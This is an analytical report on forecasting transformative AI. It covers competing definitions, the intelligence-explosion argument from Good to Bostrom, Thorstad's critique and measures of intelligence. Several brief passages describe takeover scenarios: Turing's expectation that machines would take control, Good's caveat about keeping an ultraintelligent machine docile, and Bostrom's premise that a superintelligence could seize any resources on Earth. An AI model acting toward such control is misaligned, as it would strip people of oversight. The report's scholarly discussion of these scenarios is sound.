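# Is Intelligence the Right Measure for Forecasting Transformative AI?

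## What forecasts of transformative AI are forecasts of

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that brings a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. For about a decade, forecasters have tried to predict when it will arrive, using surveys of experts, prediction markets, projections of computing power and extrapolations of what AI systems can do. Many forecasts give a date for when machines will match or surpass human intelligence. Others give a date for faster economic growth, the automation of most work, or some other change in the world. These dates can be decades apart even when the forecasters hold similar views about the technology.

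*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay published in Asterisk in November 2025, sets out what two opposed camps agree on. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen had written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon become far more capable than people. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had written *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that AI will spread through the economy about as gradually as electricity did. At a workshop in July 2025, members of the two camps looked for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed and, to their surprise, found none. Both camps thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI systems would outscore expert humans on every capability benchmark (a standard test for AI systems) in the technical reports for the leading models of the day. Neither would be much surprised if, at the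 end of 2029, AI systems still could not reliably book a flight on an ordinary website. Both expected the world of early 2029 to look basically as it did when they wrote. Yet Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expect AI to transform the world radically within a decade, while Kapoor and Narayanan expect people to outperform the best AI systems at many jobs for at least another 50 years.

Part of that gap still comes from different expectations about ability, but further in the future. The *AI 2027* team's median dates for what the essay calls "strong AGI" fall between 2030 and 2035. These are systems that can do virtually everything people do, as well as the best people, but faster and more cheaply. Kapoor and Narayanan do not expect such systems soon. Both camps accept that the world would not stay normal if somebody built and deployed them within ten years. So the essay does not quite isolate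 the disagreement about what effects a given level of ability would have.

To isolate the effect of factors other than ability, a forecast has to hold ability fixed. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) described three scenarios for what AI systems could do by 2030 and asked economists, AI experts and forecasters with a proven record of accuracy to forecast the US economy under each. They told respondents that the scenarios described capabilities, not adoption. In the fastest scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outperforms every freelance software engineer and paralegal, does years of research in months or days, and runs robots that can help in any home or factory. Even in this scenario, the median economist expected annual growth of only 3.5% by 2050, compared with 2.5% with no scenario assumed.

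The economists were far from sure of this. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same study, their 80% intervals for growth under the fast scenario ran from 1% to 7% a year. Over 25 years, 1% annual growth enlarges an economy by about 28%, and 7% enlarges it more than fivefold, so they thought the same AI capabilities could lead to very different economies. Those who expected little change pointed out that productivity gains came decades after electrification and personal computers spread, and that power plants and data centres take years to build.

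*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) attributes the spread in growth forecasts largely to AI researchers anticipating human-level systems when most economists do not. But when Karger and colleagues tested this explanation against their own data, they found that most of the disagreement among their experts about long-run economic outcomes came from different beliefs about the effects of highly capable AI, and less of it from different beliefs about the pace of progress. Economists and AI experts gave almost the same combined probability, 61% and 62%, to the moderate and fast scenarios. The two groups could still differ over the fast scenario alone, and the survey covers only one country's economy. Even so, the results count against the idea that experts who agreed about AI's capabilities would also agree about its economic effects. Karger and colleagues conclude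 that a forecast of those effects is unavoidably a joint forecast of capability and diffusion (the spread of a technology into actual use).

### Terms for a system and a term for a change

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people on most or all cognitive tasks, but definitions differ in how much they require. Strong AGI, as the Asterisk essay defines it, must equal top humans at learning, adapting and working together. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) requires only that AI do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. Language models largely drafted this report for the research organisation RAND, and staff checked it.

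Human-level machine intelligence, which survey researchers usually call high-level machine intelligence, also has very different definitions. In a 2014 survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, it meant AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. In the more recent surveys that Sarma and colleagues discuss, it means machines that outperform people at every task.

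Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every intellectual activity. The standard definition, from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, concerns cognitive performance across virtually all domains of interest.

Each of these terms describes a system. An AGI could pass every test its makers gave it and still change nothing outside the company's data centre. The term "transformative AI" refers instead to large effects on human well-being, the economy and state power, whatever capabilities produce them, as LessWrong's *Transformative AI* notes. A set of fairly narrow systems could qualify if their effects were large enough.

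The distinction is not perfectly sharp. Kapoor and Narayanan regard AGI as a joint property of a system and its environment, because they think nobody can build it without long feedback from real-world use. A definition in terms of economically valuable work also depends on what the economy values. But the distinction still matters a good deal for forecast dates. Sarma and colleagues separate technical capability, operational deployment and societal transformation, which may arrive at different times, and they attribute much, but not all, of the apparent disagreement about AGI to people confusing the three. People with similar training who look at the same data, sometimes in the same organisation, still reach very different conclusions.

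### Karnofsky's definition

The usual definition of transformative AI comes from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) wanted a term for the kind of AI that mattered most to a funder, whether or not it resembled a human. He roughly defined it as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He chose a looser term than AGI or superintelligence because the impact might come from a handful of domains. An AI that read the scientific literature, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments might speed up technology as much as the industrial revolution did while lacking many ordinary human abilities.

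Since the rough definition leaves so much to judgment, Karnofsky added a more detailed one. AI counts as transformative if it meets any of these conditions:

- It can do everything that human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that people later credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- It can do, unaided and at about the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of all wages.
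- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, for instance as surveillance technology or autonomous weapons.

Some of these conditions concern what AI can do, and others concern its effects. The condition about jobs concerns ability, so a system could meet it before any employer had changed anything. The condition about surveillance and weapons concerns effects. The condition about scientists concerns both, and nobody could confirm it until long after the systems existed, when the technology they produced had received the credit. Karnofsky says that neither of his definitions strictly implies the other, though he thinks anything that met the detailed one would quite likely meet the rough one. That judgment depends on a prediction about how AI's abilities would affect the world.

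The choice of definition also affects Karnofsky's own forecast. Using the detailed definition, he put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. One of his inputs, which he used with strong reservations, was the Müller and Bostrom survey. He reasoned that high-level machine intelligence is mostly a stricter concept than transformative AI, so a date for it is roughly a latest date for transformative AI. That reasoning is sound if a sufficiently able system meets the definition of transformative AI as soon as it exists. Under the rough definition, it also requires a premise about how long the transition takes once such systems exist.

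### How large a change

Open Philanthropy later found that most people took the phrase "comparable to the industrial revolution" to mean something much too small, on the scale of the "fourth industrial revolution" of business literature. To correct this, it published Luke Muehlhauser's charts of six historical measures: life expectancy at birth, GDP per person, the share of people in extreme poverty, energy use per person, the capacity to make war, and the share of people who live in a democracy.

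In the estimates behind the charts, which Muehlhauser collected in *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, average life expectancy varied by only about five years for nearly three millennia before industrialisation. By 2000, it was about 36 years above its pre-industrial peak. World GDP per person, in 1990 international dollars, stayed between roughly 90 and 200 from ancient times to 1800, then reached 300 by 1850 and 6,539 by 2000. The Black Death and the two world wars had very small effects by comparison.

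Muehlhauser notes that he found no long-run data on happiness or social trust, and that his series for energy and war-making cover only the most developed regions of the West and the East. He also assumes that the industrial revolution caused the changes that followed it, which he says may well be wrong. These limits do not much weaken the point about size.

Timing is a harder problem. According to a footnote to the Open Philanthropy charts, the organisation's forecast of transformative AI within a few decades could be correct if developments by then had made the impact more or less inevitable, even if the impact itself came later. The effects of the industrial revolution, for example, may have been all but certain by 1810, when most of them still lay ahead. Yet an economist in 1810 with perfect data on world output per person would have seen almost nothing unusual. If the forecast is of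 the point at which the impact becomes inevitable, the GDP charts show the size of the impact but are a poor guide to when that point comes.

### Levels of transformation

"Transformative" can also be too coarse a word. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, start from what they take to be common to all transformative technologies, namely practically irreversible change. A change is practically irreversible if, once it has occurred, no motivated group could undo it with the will, knowledge and resources available. Such changes then differ in breadth, meaning how many parts of life they touch, and in extremity, meaning how large they are for their time. This gives three levels:

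| Level | Change that the AI could bring | Historical analogue |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Practically irreversible, mainly in one domain such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons and their effect on warfare |
| Transformative | Practically irreversible, across most important aspects of life and society | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative | As broad, and extreme enough to alter the measures of human progress radically | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

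Karnofsky and the rest of this reference use "transformative AI" to mean what is called *radically* transformative here. AI with an impact on a par with electricity's would fall short of that level.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone define every level by the *potential* for change, because nobody can be certain in advance what effects a given kind of system will have. For example, they thought that existing surveillance technology could already permanently change the ability of authoritarian governments to suppress dissent, but that whether it did would depend more on politics than on engineering. Defining levels by potential lets researchers classify a system before its effects arrive, which is useful to anyone who wants to prepare. But it also makes the classification hard to disprove, because if little changes, one can always say that the potential went unused.

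The levels also don't have to come in order. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think radical change might arrive without smaller transformations first to serve as a warning.

### Targets and indicators

A forecast's *target* is the event whose date it predicts. An *indicator* is a quantity that people watch because they think it changes before the target occurs or at the same time. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone treat a pervasive rise in productivity as a key indicator of change on the level of electricity. They acknowledge, however, that such technologies often raise productivity only after many complementary inventions, so this indicator may lag behind the change.

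Whether something is a target or an indicator depends on the forecast. Some forecasters take the automation of AI research as their target. Sarma and colleagues treat it as the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability, and suggest that planners with long timelines should revise their assumptions if AI systems automate more than half of AI research.

People can also disagree about whether an indicator is informative. Kapoor and Narayanan hold that most AI benchmarks have poor construct validity, meaning a high score does not establish that a system has the ability the test is named for. A system might fix software bugs on a benchmark better than any engineer and still be unable to replace an engineer. *AI 2027* accepts that there is a gap between benchmark performance and real-world ability but considers it smaller, and it counts some benchmarks of research engineering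 as important evidence of how close AI research is to being automated.

### Four jobs for a measure

People can use a measure of progress towards transformative AI for four purposes: to define the event they mean, to help predict it long beforehand, to warn that it is near while there is still time to act, and to settle afterwards whether it happened. This division is the report's own, and none of the works above uses it in this form.

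Medicine routinely keeps these jobs apart. Measles is infection with a particular virus. A thermometer can give early warning of it, since the fever usually comes some days before the rash, though many other things also cause fevers. To predict a case before there is any fever, a doctor would ask whether the patient had been near someone infected. To check a year later whether an unvaccinated patient had had measles, a doctor would look for antibodies in the blood, which are no help as an early warning. It would be odd to reject the thermometer because it doesn't define measles, or to define measles by temperature because fever is a useful warning.

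How early a warning must come depends on its purpose. Sarma and colleagues recommend that safety and security measures respond to new capabilities, while workforce policy can respond to effects already visible in the labour market. An unemployment figure might therefore come in time to plan a retraining programme but much too late to decide whether to release a dangerous system.

Forecasters have proposed measures that fall into five families. Cognitive measures compare AI systems with people on mental tasks. Research measures concern how much scientific work, and AI research in particular, is done by machines. Economic measures include growth, productivity and the share of paid work that machines do. Physical measures concern robots, energy and machines' ability to maintain and copy themselves. Social measures concern how widely people adopt AI, how institutions change in response, and who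 ends up with power. The families overlap, and Karnofsky's detailed definition draws on at least three of them.

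## The argument that surpassing human intelligence is the decisive event

The argument that the decisive event will be machines surpassing human intelligence dates from the first years of computing. In 1951 Alan Turing thought that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers, and that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. Muehlhauser (2012) quotes the passage in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, proposed a mechanism. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he wrote that once a machine was good enough, people could use it to design a better one, and an "explosion" would follow.

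Later writers mostly quote the version of this argument in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

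I. J. Good thought that going from human-level intelligence to far beyond it would add little to the cost. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he guessed that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the potential of a human baby would cost many times more, but one with the potential of a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than that. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

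Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the argument its popular name in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He cared less than Good about where the superior intelligence came from. Besides AI, he listed large computer networks together with their users, close links between people and computers, and biological improvements to the human brain. But he called the superiority itself the essence of the Singularity, and without it he expected only a "glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed." He argued by analogy with evolution that people can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can run "what if" experiments in their heads instead of trying everything out in the world. Minds that ran such experiments much faster still would leave people about as far behind as people have left other animals.

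In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil described a more gradual transition. He argued that information technology had improved exponentially for a century and would keep doing so, and that people would merge with their machines rather than be overtaken by them. He expected a machine to match human intelligence in 2029 but put the Singularity 16 years later, in 2045, so for him reaching human level is a milestone and not the decisive event.

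Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is closer to Good's view. Bostrom divides progress into optimisation power, which is the design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by its quality, and recalcitrance, which is the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. At what he calls the crossover, most of the design effort comes from the AI itself, and a feedback loop begins. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a summary written for an online reading group, Bostrom thought the rise from human level to superintelligence would probably be fast (minutes to days) or medium (months to years), though he did not exclude a slow one.

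### The four premises

None of these writers sets out the argument as a numbered list, but they all rely on some version of these premises:

1. Machines can exceed people at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing better machines is an intellectual activity.
3. Each improvement makes the next one easy enough that progress speeds up.
4. Far greater intelligence brings far greater power to change the world.

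Premises 1 and 2 imply only that machines could someday design machines better than people do. If steady, unspectacular progress followed, machine intelligence would still be worth tracking, since more capable machines would presumably have larger effects, but nothing special would happen at the human level.

Intelligence is a good *target* only if premises 3 and 4 are both true. If progress speeds up sharply once machines do the designing, a machine slightly more intelligent than people will soon lead to a far more intelligent one. If far greater intelligence also brings far greater power, the world changes soon after that. A forecaster could then use the date when machines surpass people as a rough date for both the transformation and the end of the time to prepare. If premise 3 is true but premise 4 is false, AI systems might become brilliant within months and still have to wait for laboratories,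 factories and permits. In the reverse case, the power of AI grows gradually and the human level is one point among many on the way.

Even someone who accepts all four premises might choose to forecast the automation of AI research instead of general superiority, because the explosion requires superiority only at designing machines. A system that was bad at writing novels and at diplomacy could still start the feedback loop. Bostrom's crossover therefore depends on who does the design work, not on how an AI compares with people across the board. Good did have some reason to expect automated research and general superiority to arrive together. He suspected that ordinary language, or something like it, was essential to scientific imagination, which would mean that a machine able to do research needed broad abilities.

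The argument also depends on which humans the machine has to surpass. Good compares it with any one person, but no one person designs a computer. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, noted that producing a new chip then took about 400 engineers. He also excluded companies and the scientific community from his definition of superintelligence because, he argued, they are not intellects, and nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". So a machine that outdoes the best engineer might still contribute less than the industry it is supposed to outpace, unless its owners can run many copies. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) use a stricter comparison in their restatement of the argument, where the intelligence explosion ends with systems far more capable than biological humanity as a whole.

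Good himself described how AI could matter a great deal without surpassing human intelligence. If machine intelligence had a ceiling, he expected machines with immense memories and a little intelligence. They would translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, though mostly without inspiration by the standards of gifted people. He thought even these machines would almost certainly transform scientific research and trading, but he also thought there was probably no ceiling.

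Premise 4 is the least developed of the four in these texts. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a university's map of the book's central argument, states the premise as follows: an early superintelligence has the cognitive *and physical* means to bring any resources on Earth under its control. Including physical means makes this a larger claim than one about thinking. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, calls the belief that thinking alone is enough "thinkism". A later section covers this dispute.

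### Whether each improvement speeds up the next

Premise 3 is about rates of growth, so some simple mathematics helps. Bostrom's model is

dI/dt = O / R

where I is intelligence, O is optimisation power and R is recalcitrance. If O and R are constant, intelligence grows by the same amount every year. If O rises in proportion to I because the AI does the designing, while R stays constant, growth is exponential. Bostrom's explosion requires one more assumption, which is that R falls as I rises, in inverse proportion. Then dI/dt is proportional to I², and growth is hyperbolic, meaning that the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. In one of Bostrom's examples, intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

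The philosopher David Thorstad makes the most thorough attack on these assumptions in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent quantity and that machines may approach the human level, but he denies that there is good evidence for the growth that is supposed to follow. The singularity hypothesis requires accelerating growth that continues until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. For the philosopher David Chalmers, the machine must be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

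Thorstad first argues that defenders of premise 3 bear the burden of proof, because many quantities grow explosively for a while and then level off. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population and found that it would reach infinity in 2026. The population in 2026 is a little over eight billion. Defenders of the premise therefore have to show that growth will stay fast over many rounds of improvement, and evidence that it was fast at one point is not enough. Chalmers, for instance, argues that a small difference in design ability explains why Turing could design a computer while an average person could design nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing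 but much worse at designing computers.

Another objection is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where people catch the easiest fish first and don't put them back. American regulators approved over 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Between 1971 and 2014 the chip industry kept up Moore's law, the doubling of transistor counts about every two years, but its research productivity fell eighteen-fold. Thorstad thinks the difficulty lies in the problems themselves, so it would remain if machines replaced human researchers.

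Defenders can accept all of this, since the growth models of Tom Davidson and David Roodman, which Thorstad cites, already include diminishing returns to research. An explosion remains possible in these models because the amount of research can grow faster than its difficulty. Thorstad's own figures are consistent with this reply. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014 while research effort rose eighteen-fold, so each doubling took roughly 14% more effort than the one before. If each doubling of the machines' capacity added more than 14% to the research effort, the doublings would come faster and faster, even as ideas became harder to find.

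This also affects one of Thorstad's criticisms of Bostrom. Bostrom supports falling recalcitrance by assuming that computers improved along the lines of Moore's law with roughly constant effort. Thorstad is right that the effort was not constant. But Bostrom defines recalcitrance as the effort needed per additional *unit*, not per doubling, and the effort needed per additional transistor fell more than 100,000-fold over the same period. Thorstad's correction therefore weakens Bostrom's case for falling recalcitrance in hardware but does not overturn it.

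However, Thorstad's case is much stronger when he argues that growth in hardware doesn't bring proportional growth in intelligence. He cites a study by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. In each domain, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, yet few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. If each doubling of hardware adds a fixed amount of intelligence, it adds a smaller and smaller percentage. Eventually the extra research effort falls below the 14% needed to keep the process going, and progress slows.

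But whether a gain counts as linear depends on the scale. Chess and Go players are usually compared by Elo ratings, and a lead of 400 Elo points corresponds to odds of about ten to one. A steady rise in Elo is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Thorstad asks defenders of the hypothesis which notion of intelligence they have in mind, and the same question applies to the linear gains he reports. He also asks them to name a performance measure that grows exponentially, and says nobody has offered a plausible one. One candidate, proposed by the research organisation METR in 2025, is the length of tasks that AI systems complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take skilled humans. That length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. But developers were also increasing their spending and computing power exponentially over those years, so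 the trend doesn't show that AI's own contributions would keep intelligence growing at that rate.

Bottlenecks are a further obstacle. If nine-tenths of a process can run arbitrarily fast and the rest cannot speed up, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Improving AI hardware involves mining, power generation and building chip plants, and Thorstad doubts that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. That seems right, and it is a serious objection to predictions of an explosion within hours or days. It is a weaker objection to the claim that progress would speed up considerably, since a tenfold acceleration would still fit a decade of progress into a year.

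The best circuits already use transistors only about ten times the diameter of an atom, more transistors in the same area produce more heat, and new chip plants cost billions of dollars. These facts rule out endless growth in computing power, as Bostrom had already acknowledged. In 1998 he gave Moore's law little predictive power beyond about 15 years, although he also pointed out that it had survived the changes from relays to vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. The forecast depends on whether the limits lie just above the human level or far above it, and the state of chip manufacturing provides little evidence about that.

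Bostrom's more detailed reasons for expecting low recalcitrance are not strong. He suggests, for example, that an AI might improve rapidly by absorbing the Library of Congress or by moving to larger existing computers. Thorstad answers that these improvements are plausible, but that Bostrom gives no reason to think they would produce superintelligence. A reader commenting on *Superintelligence 6* objected that developers had probably already used up such one-off gains, so the argument depends on a huge increase in optimisation power. Developers have since trained language models on about as much text as a great national library holds. The models improved a lot, but none became superintelligent as a result.

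Thorstad makes a good case that nobody has shown the strong form of the singularity hypothesis to be likely, but premise 3 can still be true in a weaker form. He concedes that diminishing returns may not severely threaten research that takes us "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. How much acceleration the argument needs depends on premise 4. A short acceleration is enough if AI would transform the world at slightly above human level, but a very long one is needed if that would take a machine as far above us as we are above mice. Measurements of how much AI systems now speed up AI research are more direct evidence on premise 3 than the history of chips, and they belong in the discussion of automated research.

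### How the futurists chose their dates

In 1962 Good guessed, "for what it is worth", that his intelligent machines would arrive in 1978. He explained how he estimated their cost, starting from the ten billion neurons in the human cortex, but not how he chose the year. By 1965 he was more cautious, and thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970), he still expected one within a few decades. All but the vaguest of these forecasts have failed, since no system in October 2026 far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.

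Vinge based his date largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. At a 1992 workshop, most participants had accepted an estimate that machines would match the brain's raw computing power in 10 to 40 years. A minority thought that single neurons might compute far more than people generally believed, which would have left computers up to ten orders of magnitude short. Vinge expected the software to come after the hardware. In his abstract, he predicted that the technological means for superhuman intelligence would exist within 30 years, by 2023. But he had heard the complaint that AI enthusiasts had been saying "thirty years" for thirty years, so he also gave fixed dates, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, which ends in a little over four years.

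Vinge also said that if the Singularity were not on its way, hardware would begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex design work. Transistor counts kept rising well beyond that, so this warning sign did not appear when he said it might. One symptom he expected as the Singularity approached was the automation of higher and higher-level jobs. He did not propose a way to measure this automation, but it could serve as an economic indicator alongside any measure of intelligence.

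In 1998, Bostrom argued for expecting superintelligence within the first third of this century. He estimated that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations a second, multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal. Hans Moravec had estimated only 10¹⁴ by scaling up from the retina. The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. If computing power doubled every 12 to 18 months, supercomputers would reach Moravec's estimate between 2004 and 2008 and Bostrom's between 2015 and 2024. Bostrom allowed up to another decade for AI researchers to get access to such machines, and argued that neuroscience would supply much of the software.

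The hardware forecast was very accurate. Supercomputers passed 10¹⁴ operations a second in 2005 and 10¹⁷ in 2018. Human-level AI did not arrive with them, and the software that has since come closest to it was built more by training on huge amounts of text than by applying detailed knowledge of the brain. Bostrom's deadline of about 2033 has not passed. In *Superintelligence* he more cautiously said only that human-level machine intelligence had a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by mid-century and might come much sooner or much later.

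Kurzweil's dates come from the same kind of comparison. In 2005 he put the brain at about 10¹⁶ calculations a second and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by around 2020. He thought scientists would need until the late 2020s to understand the brain well enough to write the software, so he predicted that by 2029 a machine could pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by conversation. He dated the Singularity to 2045 because he expected the computing capacity added that year to be a billion times that of all the human brains alive in 2005, a change he thought profound enough to deserve the name. This assumed that by then $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations a second and the world would spend about $1 trillion a year on computing.

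Kurzweil chose the factor of a billion, and nothing in particular happens when it is reached. At his own growth rate, a factor of a million would have put the date seven or eight years before 2045. The price of computing has also fallen more slowly than he projected. In 2020 a graphics card costing under $1,000 performed about 3 × 10¹³ standard calculations a second, some 300 times fewer than he expected. Yet his 2029 date looks far less eccentric now than it did in 2005, and he kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). In 2002 he publicly bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass a demanding Turing test by 2029, with judges questioning each candidate for two hours. The bet has clear rules for settling it, which the 2045 prediction lacks.

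None of these derivations uses premise 3 or premise 4. Vinge, Bostrom and Kurzweil estimated when computers would match the brain's processing power and then added an allowance for software. The argument about an explosion explains why that date should matter but doesn't help estimate it. So whether a predicted date turns out to be right or wrong is weak evidence about the argument.

### Dates that fall within a lifetime

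In 2007 Kelly offered a less flattering explanation of such dates. He suspected that hopeful predictions cluster just before the latest date at which they could come true while the person who made them is still alive. This date is called the Maes-Garreau point. Kelly named the pattern the Maes-Garreau law, after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had both noticed that people who hoped for technological immortality tended to expect it just in time to benefit from it.

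The four writers here don't fit the pattern very well. Good was born in 1916 and would have been about 61 in 1978, the year he chose. Bostrom, born in 1973, will be about 60 at the end of the period he chose, the first third of this century. Vinge, who died in 2024, would have been in his mid-eighties at the end of his. Kurzweil comes closest to what Kelly had in mind. He will be 97 in 2045, and he has written books on living long enough to benefit from the medicine he expects.

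Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the suspicion on a much larger sample in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). Their database contained 257 predictions about AI made from 1950 onwards, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. They compared these dates with the predictors' life expectancies and found no sign of the clustering that the Maes-Garreau law implies.

Over a third of the predictors put human-level AI between 15 and 25 years after the time of writing, whichever decade they were writing in. Good's predicted date of 1978 was 16 years away when he published it, and Kurzweil's 2029 was 24 years away in 2005. Experts disagreed widely with one another, and their predictions looked much like those of non-experts and like earlier predictions that had already failed. A date about 20 years away is near enough to interest an audience but too far away for anyone to check soon.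 Twenty years could also be an honest estimate in any given year, but it can't have been correct in all of the 1960s, 1980s and 2000s.

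## Whether intelligence is one quantity that machines can exceed

Good's argument requires intelligence to be something a machine can have more of than any person. But the philosopher Magnus Vinding distinguishes two meanings of the word. It can mean cognitive ability, what a single mind or system can do by thinking. It can also mean goal-achieving capacity, the ability to achieve a wide range of goals by any means. Cognitive ability is only part of this capacity, because people have also needed tools, institutions and materials to build skyscrapers and send spacecraft to the Moon.

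If intelligence means the ability to achieve goals, the claim that it drives progress is nearly true by definition. People want to invent things and produce more goods, so a civilisation that gets better at achieving its goals will usually do more of both. If intelligence means cognitive ability, the claim could be false, because a shortage of energy or laboratories might hold progress back however well people thought. Test scores are evidence only of cognitive ability, so an argument is flawed if it defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, cites test scores to show that machines will soon have more of it than people, and concludes that machines will soon achieve more than people do.

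### Legg and Hutter's measure

The best-known attempt to turn intelligence into a single number is *Universal Intelligence* (2007) by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. They define intelligence informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then formally as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent. Formally, it is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything the agent has observed and done so far.
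- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward. The reward is a number that indicates how well the agent is doing, so every environment comes with its own goal.
- E is the set of all environments whose rules a computer could calculate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, between 0 and 1.
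- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ(π), the sum, is the agent's universal intelligence.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, halving the weight for each extra bit of complexity. They reason from Occam's razor that an intelligent agent prefers the simplest explanation that fits what it has seen, and this weighting rewards agents, on average, for doing so.

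Under this definition, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue has very low intelligence because it earns a high reward in one fairly complex environment and almost none elsewhere. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward, and usually repeats the best one, ranks above Deep Blue because it can exploit simple patterns almost anywhere.

Nobody can calculate Υ for a real system, because it depends on K(μ), which can only be approximated. Finding K(μ) would require checking whether any program shorter than the best one known also describes the environment. Some of those programs never finish running, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify which ones.

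*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) raises two further problems. First, K depends on the reference machine, the computer on which the programs run. Legg and Hutter regard this as minor because changing the machine adds at most a constant to any program's length. But the weights are powers of two, so a constant of only 20 bits can change an environment's weight about a millionfold. Second, environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determine an agent's score. A hundred bits is about as much information as a dozen typed characters. Describing how to run a hospital or design a chip takes far more, so the abilities that matter most to forecasters would barely affect the score.

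The formula also doesn't specify where the agent ends and the environment begins. If the agent is a lone scientist, the laboratory is part of the environment and Υ is closer to a measure of cognitive ability. If the agent is the whole research institute, Υ is closer to a measure of goal-achieving capacity. The same question comes up with real AI systems, which usually run inside other software.

### The case against a single scale

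Kelly argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. If it had only one, zoologists should be able to rank animals as different as parrots, octopuses, blue whales and gorillas, but no evidence supports such a ranking. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and a calculator is far better than any person at arithmetic. Kelly also expects trade-offs, so that a mind built to do everything will do each task worse than a mind specialised for it. He compares minds with machines that do physical work, which collectively outrun and outlift us, although no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does.

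These examples show that many pairs of minds have no clear order, but some pairs may still have one. A system that is better than another at every task is ahead however one weights the tasks. Good's ultraintelligent machine would be ahead of humans in this way, because he defined it as far surpassing *all* the intellectual activities of any person. Such a machine might be impossible to build, but calling it "smarter than humans" would have a clear meaning.

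The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) make a more careful version of the argument in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and they accept that it can be more or less general. But they deny that it can be reduced to a single scale without arbitrary choices. To build such a scale, a researcher would have to divide thinking into types of task, weight each type, measure performance on each and combine the results. Another researcher could make equally reasonable choices and get a very different answer.

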